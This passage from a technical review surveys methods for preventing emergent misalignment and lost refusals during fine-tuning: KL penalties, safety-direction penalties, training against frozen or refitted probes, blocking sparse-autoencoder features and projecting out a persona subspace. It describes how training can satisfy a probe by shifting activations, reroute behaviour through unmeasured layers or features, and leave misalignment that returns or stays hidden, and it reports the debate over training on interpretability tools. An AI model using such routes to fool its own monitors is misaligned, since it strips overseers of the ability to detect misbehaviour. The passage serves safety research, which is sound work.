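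The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to the general questions by at least 90 per cent on every data set, although its data did not include those questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they found that narrow fine-tuning shifts hidden states in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and general prompts. A penalty that limits the shift on one set of prompts may therefore also limit it on the other, but this is not guaranteed.

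### What the KL term costs

Because the KL term applied to the training examples, it also worked against learning from them. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 left the narrow behaviour intact, at 52.5 per cent, but 10.3 per cent of general answers were still misaligned. At 0.3, no general answers were misaligned, but the narrow figure fell to 6.6 per cent. A weight of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and kept nearly all of the narrow only on the code data. Most figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. For example, the figure for the legal data with the same KL weight is 2.2 per cent in the main results and 3.0 in the sweep over weights.

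A penalty that stops a model from learning bad medical advice can also stop it from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the operators exchange meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three versions with changed operators. LDIFS did about as well, which again suggests that it hardly constrained the model. With KL, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 per cent, the same as before training.

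The balance between the two losses doesn't fully explain this failure. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. With a KL weight of 0.1 and the fine-tuned distribution as the first argument of the divergence, the total loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of about 69 per cent. With the arguments reversed, that probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. Errors over several tokens would add up, but accuracy should still be well above zero. A single pass through the data may have been too short for the model to reach these probabilities.

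The KL penalty did much less harm on other tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little initial ability, accuracy was 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a KL weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent, and a weight of 1.0 lowered it to 61.3, below the untrained model's 66.3.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without a penalty, by mixing in ordinary instruction examples that misaligned models predict much less well than aligned models do. Adding 5 per cent of such data reduced broad misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

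### KL on other domains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, used a KL term to try to train a model that misbehaves only in a narrow domain. They wanted to find out why training doesn't normally produce such a model. They trained on bad medical advice and computed the KL term on questions from other domains, such as finance, so it did not directly penalise changes to the medical answers.

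Without the KL term, their model gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions and bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical ones. With a strong KL term, it gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow solution. The researchers also tried mixing in good advice from other domains, but to remove all general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice so much that the model gave it less than 5 per cent of the time. Kaczér and colleagues report much better results from mixing in data, possibly because the models and data sets were different.

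Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions. They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change in parameters. When they scaled each solution up and down, the general one reached a lower loss on the medical training data, usually at a smaller norm. They call a solution stable if noise does it little damage. To test this, they replaced the learned parameters x with

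√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is noise at right angles to x. For the same ε, the loss of the narrow solution always rose more. Norms of LoRA factors can be misleading, because A and B can exchange scale. But the researchers found the same pattern with a steering vector, a single learned vector added to the hidden states at one layer, and a single vector has no second factor to exchange scale with.

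It is less clear why the general solution should fit medical examples better. One conjecture is that a narrow model needs something like a switch that recognises medical questions, and that even rare failures of the switch add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 95 per cent of cases and 0.01 in the rest, while the general model always gives it 0.8. The narrow model has the higher average probability, 0.86, but also the higher loss, 0.33 against 0.22. An obvious objection is that language models recognise medical questions easily. A second conjecture is that a change in general character is easier to learn than a rule linking behaviour to topic.

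When the researchers removed the KL term and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned again. At an optimum of L + λ·KL, the two gradients cancel:

∇L = −λ∇KL.

Unless the gradients of the training loss and the KL term are both zero, removing the KL term leaves a slope in the training loss, and gradient descent follows it. The KL term had held the model in place without changing which solution the training loss favours. Zhang and colleagues looked for better solutions by varying the learning schedule, but none of their strong runs had both better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss.

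The speed at which a model changes back is harder to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that this was largely an effect of response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

A weak KL term can also hide broad misalignment without preventing it. At lower weights, some of Soligo and colleagues' models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. The models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers. A measurement freedom can't explain this, because scaling up the parameters changed the outputs. The KL term covered prompts outside medicine, but its weight was too low. At higher weights,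 scaling up the parameters no longer produced broad misalignment.

### Penalising movement along one direction

Zhu and colleagues studied a different failure, in which harmless training data weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, code and other subjects. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled roughly doubled. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or in two models from other families.

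The safety direction at each layer is computed from 520 harmful requests. The original model runs on each request twice, once followed by a fixed refusal and once by a compliant answer. The direction is the average difference between the two hidden states at the last token, scaled to length 1.

They used CKA to choose which layers to penalise. CKA measures the similarity between two sets of hidden states and doesn't change under rotation or overall rescaling. For each layer, they divided the change that fine-tuning caused on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones. This ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model and 15 to 19 of the larger. The table shows the results of penalising different sets of layers. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

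| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | – | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | none | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B, original | – | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | none | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
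| 7B, fine-tuned | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 reduced the average size of the displacement there from 0.47 to 0.09, but the model still fulfilled nearly as many harmful requests. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so later layers can move it along the safety direction again. Zhu and colleagues report that the displacement beyond layer 26 persisted, averaging −2.8 before the penalty and −3.0 after. Positive and negative values partly cancel in those averages, and when signs are ignored, the average size fell from 5.7 to 4.0. The penalty therefore reduced the later displacement but left most of it. The run that penalised only layers 20 and 21 gives clearer evidence that later layers compensate, because displacement in the next five layers was 2.8 times as large as it was without the penalty.

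This looks like rerouting through unmeasured layers, and extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 did restore the refusals. But nobody removed the later displacement to test whether it caused the harmful answers, and the 7B model gives reason to doubt that it did. In that model's last three layers, the average displacement was −104 both without a penalty and with the successful, narrower penalty. Penalizing layers 15 to 23 shrank it to −47, yet the model fulfilled more harmful requests than with the narrower penalty. Zhu and colleagues attribute the large values in the last layers to the growing size of the hidden states, which makes raw displacement a poor guide to safety when comparing layers.

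Their rule extends the penalty to neighbouring layers whose ratio is above 1. In the 3B model, layers 17, 18 and 33 to 35 also meet this condition, but the researchers left them out because the safety signal there was weak or only beginning. The choice of layers therefore took some judgement.

They also state a limit on what the penalty can do. For a displacement d at one of m penalised layers, and a penalty weight γ, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

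(2γ/m)·d·s.

The direct pressure acts only along s, and everything at right angles to s is free to change. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a local account, not a theorem about where training will end up, because layers share parameters and affect one another.

The penalty used only reasoning examples and no harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues argue that it carries over to all inputs because a LoRA adapter makes the same change to the weights whatever the input. But the effect of that change depends on the input. If an adapter adds (v·h)s to the hidden state h, it causes no displacement on reasoning examples where v·h = 0, but it can cause a large displacement on a harmful request where v·h is not zero. In their experiments, displacement in the penalised layers also fell on harmful requests, so the absence of harmful requests from the penalty data doesn't explain the failed runs.

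The penalty's weight had no consistent effect either. With layers 19 to 32 penalised, the 3B model fulfilled 7.7 per cent of harmful requests at a weight of 0.01, 18.0 at 0.1, 10.0 at 0.5 and 13.3 at 5.0. Judging the same answers again changed such figures by at most 1.3 points, so variation in judging can't explain these differences, though variation between training runs might.

The responses also make the successful 3B result look weaker. Of the 270 that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive reasoning loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful content before they were cut off. The judge saw only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. Only 89 of the 300 responses were short refusals or refusals after ordinary reasoning.

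## Training against a fixed or an updated probe

An anchor is only useful if the original model already behaves well. If the model helps with harmful requests, its developer needs another way to specify what should change. One option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from the model's hidden states, and then fine-tune the model to lower the probe's score.

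A linear probe computes

z = w·h + b

from a hidden state h, where w is a direction and b a constant. Developers fit w and b on labelled examples, so that z is positive for harmful text and negative for harmless text. They can then use the penalty

max(0, 1 + z),

averaged over the tokens of the model's answers. It is zero once z is at or below −1.

### How a shift satisfies the penalty

Suppose that hidden states score +2 on average for harmful answers and −2 for harmless ones, and ignore the spread around these averages. The penalty is 3 for the harmful answers and 0 for the harmless ones. Fine-tuning then adds the vector −3.5·w/‖w‖² to every hidden state. This lowers all scores by 3.5, to −1.5 and −5.5, so the penalty is zero for both groups. The groups' scores are still 4 apart, and a new probe with the same w and with b raised by 3.5 separates them exactly as well as the old probe did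 before the shift.

The later layers determine whether the behaviour also stays the same. If the next layer computes Wh + c, adding 3.5·Ww/‖w‖² to c cancels the shift exactly. Transformers such as Llama normalise the hidden state first and have no constants like c, so their later layers can cancel a shift only approximately.

The penalty pushes training towards this solution. Its gradient with respect to h is w for every token that scores above −1, so it directly pushes all those hidden states in the same direction. The same weights produce the hidden states for harmless text, so those can easily move too. Rescaling would not work here because, if b = 0, multiplying by a positive factor cannot make a positive score negative.

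Using several linear probes doesn't prevent the shift either. The hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so finding a single vector that lowers the scores of 16 probes by 3.5 each means solving 16 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. This is always possible if the probes' directions are linearly independent.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests this in practice. For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that removes the direction in a model's activations that leads it to refuse. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

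They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public data set, and gave each token the label of its whole answer. The honesty probes used labelled answers from Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors. At each training step, the model answered eight prompts from each class, and the probe scored the hidden states of those answers at layer 19 for harmfulness and at layers 20 to 35 for honesty. They trained a LoRA adapter on the penalty, for 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

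The loss also included an anchor, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on ordinary instruction-following exchanges, weighted 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. This anchor compares only outputs, so it doesn't penalize a shift in activations that later layers cancel. It also doesn't constrain the answers to harmful prompts, because its data contain no such prompts.

In some runs the researchers kept the probe frozen. In others they refitted it after every step, using the same labelled texts but the current model's hidden states. They also tried sets of 16 probes on non-linear features of the hidden state, counting a token as harmful if any of the 16 flagged it.

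With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, an automated rating from 0 to 1 of how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. The next table gives scores on 40 separate harmful prompts. For each run, the researchers chose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95 per cent of its original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

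| Model | Before training | Frozen, one probe | Frozen, 16 probes | Refitted, one probe | Refitted, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

These scores are noisy. Another table in the paper lists the two refitted Llama models at 0.35 and 0.13 on the same prompts. But the gap between frozen and refitted probes is far too large to be due to this noise.

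The hidden states moved much as in the example. Under the frozen linear probe, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average had crossed the boundary. The two groups stayed apart, and new probes separated them as well as before. This comes close to the test of undoing the suspected change and checking that the reading returns, and none of the earlier language-model cases came as close. However, the behaviour also changed, as Llama's harmfulness fell from 0.76 to 0.53 with one frozen probe.

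### Why refitting changes the result

After the shift of −3.5, refitting the probe raises b by 3.5. The scores return to +2 and −2, and the penalty on harmful answers returns to 3. Refitting cancels any shift that affects both groups equally.

The model can keep the penalty low despite refitting by writing answers that resemble the harmless examples. It could also represent harmful and harmless text so similarly that no linear probe can separate them, which would make the probe useless for oversight. The researchers refit the probe on a fixed collection of texts but apply the penalty to the model's own answers. If fine-tuning shifted the hidden states only for text in the model's own style, the probe's reading would fall and refitting would not correct it. The answers did change, since their harmfulness fell, but such a shift could still account for some of the fall in the penalty.

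The researchers also tried discarding the probe after each step and fitting a new one from scratch. This worked about as well, with harmfulness between 0.05 and 0.22 on the 40 prompts. The probe's starting point therefore matters much less than fitting it to the current hidden states.

During training, the refitted linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. This angle may overstate how much the model's representation of harm changed, because quite different directions can separate the same examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

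### What new probes can detect

To find out whether training had hidden the unwanted property, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models and measured the probes' AUROC. For harmfulness, this is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change AUROC, so it shows whether the two groups can be told apart, but not whether an existing probe still works with its old threshold. After training against a frozen probe, an auditor who relied on that probe would have missed the harmful answers.

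At each model's best layer, AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90 in models trained against refitted probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. When the researchers fitted a new probe at every layer, detection remained good at almost all of them. It got worse at some later layers only in the runs that replaced the probe at every step.

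Detection also remained accurate on a data set that the researchers had not used for training or evaluation, with an AUROC of at least 0.93 for harmfulness and 0.99 for dishonesty. It was weaker on MASK, the benchmark they used to measure honesty, where new probes reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The near-perfect figures for dishonesty come from other kinds of lies, mostly ones that a model was instructed to tell.

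The main test used texts from the original data sets, and another used answers that the original model wrote. Neither test shows how well a new probe would catch harmful text that the fine-tuned model writes, which is the text an overseer would need to catch.

### What the less harmful answers contain

A model can get a low harmfulness score without learning to refuse. In the selected models trained against refitted probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts. The researchers used simple rules to pick out broken text, then had GPT-5-mini sort the answers into categories. Many answers redirected the request to something harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the abliterated Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers only looked like compliance, such as a script for secretly mining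 cryptocurrency that called nonexistent functions.

Disrupted text also accounted for a large share, particularly with Mistral. One answer to a request for fake customer reviews was an opening sentence followed by the numbers 1 to 61. Such an answer doesn't help anyone do harm, so StrongREJECT rates it as a success.

The behaviour did change, so this isn't a case of meeting the penalty by changing the measurement instead. But no term in the loss rewarded a good answer to a harmful prompt. The probe penalty only pushed the hidden states to look harmless, and the KL anchor applied to other prompts. The behavioural score has the same gap, since it measures how little an answer helps with harm and ignores whether the answer makes sense.

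The other tests don't fill that gap. The three ability tests contain no harmful prompts, and averaging their scores can hide a loss. Llama's score for instruction following fell from 0.58 to 0.51, but the average still passed the 95 per cent threshold. The researchers also gave the models 250 safe prompts, and the models refused at most 6 per cent of them. A model that changes the subject instead of refusing could pass that test too.

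In one recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it also suggests the probe reacts partly to vocabulary. If so, changing the subject is an effective way to lower the probe's score, which may be one reason so many answers did it.

The gains were also fragile. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model trained against 16 refitted probes on a further 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that further training easily overrides a small update to an abliterated model.

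### What improved in the honesty runs

MASK first records a model's stated belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. On 100 prompts, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes. General performance stayed close to the original model's.

The researchers report that these answers remained coherent and on topic. One test had the model play a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and answer yes or no to whether members had targeted critics. It had said yes when asked plainly. Under pressure, the original model answered no and the fine-tuned model answered yes. Another prompt asked for a social media post listing proofs that the Earth is flat, and the fine-tuned model wrote a post debunking them. That counts as honest on MASK, although one could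 argue that writing persuasive text on request isn't lying.

The sizes of the gains are uncertain. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of each model, which makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new prompts. The rise from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the ranking of the three types of probe could easily change. Results also varied by category. One linear probe left honesty about statistics at 0.60, while 16 non-linear probes raised it to 0.90, but the single probe did better on disinformation (0.50 against 0.33).

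The comparison with frozen probes covers only the harmfulness models, so the honesty results don't show that refitting was necessary there.

### The dispute over training on internal measurements

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or the tools they use to inspect that process, because they need those tools to detect misbehaviour and training against them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022 when he wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

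Steven Byrnes, who quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with them about language models. He makes an exception for a different kind of system, modelled on the brain, that stores beliefs and desires separately. If the interpretability tool reads the beliefs and its output changes only the desires, no gradient directly undermines the measurement. Byrnes later added that if such a system happens to develop a form of deception that the tool misses, the reward will still reinforce it. The September study has no such separation, because the gradient passes through the probe into the layers that the probe reads.

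Neel Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends studying the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He wrote it in February, partly in response to criticism of Goodfire, a company whose essay *Intentional Design* sets out a plan to use interpretability tools to steer what models learn. Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He doesn't know whether the technique would be good for safety on balance, and thinks researchers should find out.

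He also expected that developers could probably fit a new probe that works after training against a frozen one. The September study confirms this for harmfulness. After training against a frozen linear probe, newly fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, almost the same as before training. He was more worried about refitting the probe regularly, which he thought would probably make the technique more effective but would also tend to produce models that are hard to probe. In the study, refitting was more effective, but the models remained easy to probe.

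In reply to a commenter, however, Nanda said that refitting the probe and continuing to train would "eventually" break the ability to probe. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps, in which the model wrote 800 answers, and the honesty runs lasted 30 steps. Both are very short by the standards of commercial model training. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. Earlier experiments by other groups found that training against a detector can produce either better behaviour or evasion, depending on the detector and the training method.

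Another commenter on Nanda's post argued that developers need to keep a detector that training has never touched. Developers who train on outputs can still check the internals, but if they train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, the model may only have learned to hide them. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, so others may still work after linear probes fail. The researchers didn't test this, because they checked the finished models only with new linear probes, which still worked. In the main test, these new probes learned from the same labelled data as the probes used in training, so they were not fully independent of training.

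Those labels are also the biggest difference between the experiment and the situation that worries Mowshowitz. The researchers had plenty of examples of harmful and dishonest text, and they knew the frozen probes had failed because they could measure the behaviour separately. A developer looking for a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet would have neither the examples to refit a probe nor a behavioural test to reveal the failure.

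*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) accepts Yudkowsky's point but notes that some methods may reduce misalignment much faster than they reduce interpretability. In the September study, Mistral's harmfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.01 with 16 refitted probes, while the AUROC of a new probe fell from 0.88 to 0.85. This is strong evidence against the claim that training on a probe always destroys what the probe measures, at least for short runs on properties with good labels.

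Developers may not need to take the risk. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without using the model's internals, reduced Mistral's harmfulness score to 0.15 with 750 pairs and 0.11 with 5,000. It worked much less well on the abliterated Llama model, which scored 0.52 and 0.59. But the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, scored 0.09 on the same prompts and refused in plain words.

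## Blocking selected features to prevent emergent misalignment

A probe can detect harmfulness through signals that don't contribute to the model's answers. A more targeted approach is to find the features that cause a behaviour and penalise fine-tuning for strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this against emergent misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*. It worked well for one pass through the training data, but with longer training the misalignment came back while the penalty stayed near zero.

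### How to find the features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire to compare this model with the original. The autoencoder has about 131,000 features and takes the hidden states after layer 20 of 32 as input.

They ran both models on 44 general prompts, including jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's refusals), and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed. They kept the 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

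A feature can change along with a behaviour without causing it, so they tested these candidates by steering. If d is a feature's decoder vector scaled to length 1, steering replaces the hidden state of every token at layer 20 with

h + α·14.9·d,

where 14.9 is the median length of hidden states at that layer. Pushing the original model in the direction in which the feature had changed should induce misalignment if the feature is a cause. Pushing the misaligned model the other way should repair it. They used strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 for these two tests, added the two effects together, and kept up to 40 features from each group.

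For each remaining feature, they then looked for the strongest push that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Their main set is the 20 features that best repaired the misaligned model at that strength, chosen from those that could also induce some misalignment in the original model.

Using causal tests to select the features made a difference. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest changes reduced it only partly.

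### A penalty in one direction

Let K⁺ be the selected features that had risen and K⁻ those that had fallen. For token t, let z_k(t) be the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z⁰_k(t) its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty for one training example is the average over the answer's tokens of

Σ ReLU(z_k(t) − z⁰_k(t))² over k in K⁺, plus Σ ReLU(z⁰_k(t) − z_k(t))² over k in K⁻.

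The training loss includes this penalty with weight λ. If a K⁺ feature has an activation of 1 in the original model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned model, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If its activation falls to 0.5, it adds nothing. The penalty therefore only discourages K⁺ features from rising above their original activations, and it does not constrain any other features.

Including both groups in the penalty makes it harder to lower by rescaling the hidden state. Suppose, ignoring the autoencoder's constants, that a K⁺ feature has risen from 1 to 1.5 and a K⁻ feature has stayed at 1. Dividing the hidden state by 1.5 removes the 0.25 that the K⁺ feature adds to the penalty, but the K⁻ feature falls to 0.67 and adds 0.11. The penalty is lowest when the hidden state is divided by 1.3, which still leaves a total of 0.08, so rescaling can lower the penalty but can't remove it.

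Because the autoencoder's encoder is fixed, a shift by a single added vector could correct all 20 activations, just as one vector could satisfy a whole set of frozen probes.

### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to select features. Two language models rated the severity of misalignment from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as misaligned at 4 or 5. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and fine-tuning without the penalty raised the rate to 40 per cent. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the rate was 21 per cent and almost no answers were incoherent.

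At λ = 100,000 the misalignment rate fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent, which here includes off-topic and absurd answers. An answer judged incoherent could not also count as misaligned, so incoherent answers might account for up to 12 points of the 37-point fall. With layers 21 to 32 frozen during training, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at λ = 50,000.

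Penalising the 20 features from the finance model also worked for other training data. Averaged over six domains, a penalty with λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models were only 4 per cent less likely, in relative terms, to give the narrow bad advice they were trained to give. A KL penalty and three other methods all gave worse trade-offs.

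A set of 42 features did better still, although the paper's figures for it conflict. At λ = 10,000, the appendix reports a 97 per cent reduction in misalignment in one place and 95.1 per cent in another. It also gives two figures for how much the narrow behaviour increased, 40 and 25 per cent.

The number of features penalised mattered more than any single feature. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but penalising only the three added after the tenth had little effect. This suggests that several features can produce the behaviour, and that blocking some leaves the others available.

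### The return of misalignment

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties. One such model, which they studied in detail, was trained for two epochs (about 180 updates) with λ = 3,000. It gave misaligned answers to about 32 per cent of the test prompts, even though its penalty had stayed near zero throughout training.

They take the low penalty as evidence that the blocked features had not become active again, but the penalty covers only the answers in the finance data. The 20 features could be inactive on those answers and active on the general prompts where the misalignment appeared. Ruling this out would require recording the features' activations on the general prompts too.

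The researchers consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

- The features drifted, so that the same 20 activations no longer measure what they measured at the start.
- Layers 1 to 20 learned to produce the behaviour through other features or directions at layer 20.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, learned to recover the behaviour from a hidden state that looks harmless.

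### Tests of the later layers

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long runs with the later layers, 21 to 32, frozen. Misalignment still came back, so it can return without any change to those layers, though they may contribute when they are free to train.

Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one model into another, supports the same conclusion. While the misaligned model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced the layer-20 hidden state of each new token with the original model's, without changing any weights. Misalignment fell from about 32 per cent to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 per cent refusals. The cause of the misalignment must therefore already be present in the hidden state at layer 20, since the later layers don't produce it by themselves.

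In another experiment, they patched only the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. Patches before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. They call this weak evidence. Part of the difference comes from the design of the test, because a patch near the end of the network can affect only the few layers after it.

### Evidence for other features in the same layer

Patching replaces the whole hidden state, so it can't identify which part carries the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated their feature search, comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. They again found features at layer 20 that could induce and repair misalignment, though these were weaker. The two effects together averaged 14 percentage points per feature, compared with 24 for the original set.

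They then trained again with a penalty on both the old and new features. Misalignment was lower than with a penalty on the old ones alone, at every epoch and penalty strength shown. One would expect this if the new features had taken over from the old ones.

However, the enlarged set had 100 features instead of 20. In the paper's other experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and it made little difference which pair of models the features came from. The improvement could therefore come from the size of the set rather than from blocking the particular features that had taken over. A comparison with 100 features from the original search alone would test this.

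### How well the evidence excludes drift

Of the three explanations, only drift changes the measurement in the strict sense. The model would still carry the old signal at layer 20, but in a form the fixed encoder no longer detects.

The researchers have little direct evidence against feature drift. They cite earlier findings that autoencoder features usually keep their function when a base model is instruction-tuned. But instruction tuning doesn't penalise the features, so nothing in it favours drift. They also checked that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 hidden states well throughout the long run.

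The reconstruction check could easily miss a failure confined to the 20 features, because it averages over the whole hidden state and they are a tiny part of it. In the feature search, an average change of 0.042 in activation was enough to select a feature for further testing. Suppose the encoder missed that much activation in each of the 20 features on every token, and that their decoder vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The squared error would rise by 20 × 0.042², or about 0.035, while the squared length of a typical hidden state is 222. Larger activations on a few tokens would add more to the error.

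The frozen-layer runs provide better evidence, although the researchers used them to answer a different question. When layers 21 to 32 are frozen, they give the same output for any given hidden state as in the original model. If fine-tuning shifted or rotated the hidden states in a way that changed those layers' output, the layers could not learn to undo it. Misalignment returned anyway, so its return doesn't depend on the later layers learning a new code.

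The patching result is also evidence against a large drift. After two epochs of training, that model's later layers still produced coherent answers from the original model's hidden states. If they had adapted to very different representations, the answers should have been incoherent.

A smaller kind of drift remains possible. Suppose the encoder computes a feature's activation as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), while the later layers use only h₁. The hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1) give activations of 1 and 0, but the later layers produce the same output for both. Training could therefore lower the penalty by raising h₂ without changing the behaviour, even if the later layers are frozen. Real encoders could have the same weakness, because a feature's encoder direction generally differs from its decoder direction.

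The deletion test from the two-unit network would help here. It would project the 20 decoder vectors out of the hidden states of the model in which misalignment returned. If the misalignment survived, it must use another route. If it disappeared, the old features would still be carrying it, and their recorded activations on the same prompts would show whether the encoder had missed them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report no such test, and for the original features they reused the steering scores from before the long run.

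Rerouting through other directions at layer 20 still best explains the results as a whole. The experiments make wholesale drift unlikely, but they don't rule out a blind spot in the encoder.

### Projecting a subspace out during fine-tuning

Under a hard constraint, the optimiser has no penalty to trade off against the training loss. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set part of the hidden state to zero while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

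Nadaf found the subspace before any fine-tuning. He ran the same answer through the original model twice, once after a prompt that described the answer's writer as reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf took up to four main directions of these differences at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

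If the columns of Q are the chosen directions at one layer, with length 1 and at right angles to one another, every pass during training replaced the hidden state h with

h − Q·Qᵀh.

Rescaling can't get around this, because the component along those directions is zero however large it was before. Nadaf removed the projection before testing the model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and how often the model still gave the bad advice it was trained on.

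| Removed during training | Misaligned, one epoch | Misaligned, two epochs | Bad advice in the training domain, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 25.3% | 90.2% |
| Chosen subspace | 0.0% | 0.024% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | – | 89.4% |

The one-epoch misalignment figures cover 2,100 answers from three training runs. A single misaligned answer out of 700 would give the figure of 0.024 per cent under Nadaf's method of averaging.

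The random subspace is a weak control. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space account for, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of a hidden state's squared length, while the chosen directions account for much more. Nadaf acknowledges that this comparison can't separate the effect of removing these particular directions from the effect of removing any directions the model uses heavily.

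### Whether the hard constraint prevents rerouting

Nadaf contrasts the projection, which still worked after a second epoch, with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, which did not. The two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Feature penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Layers covered | 20, of 32 | 18, 24 and 30, of 48 |
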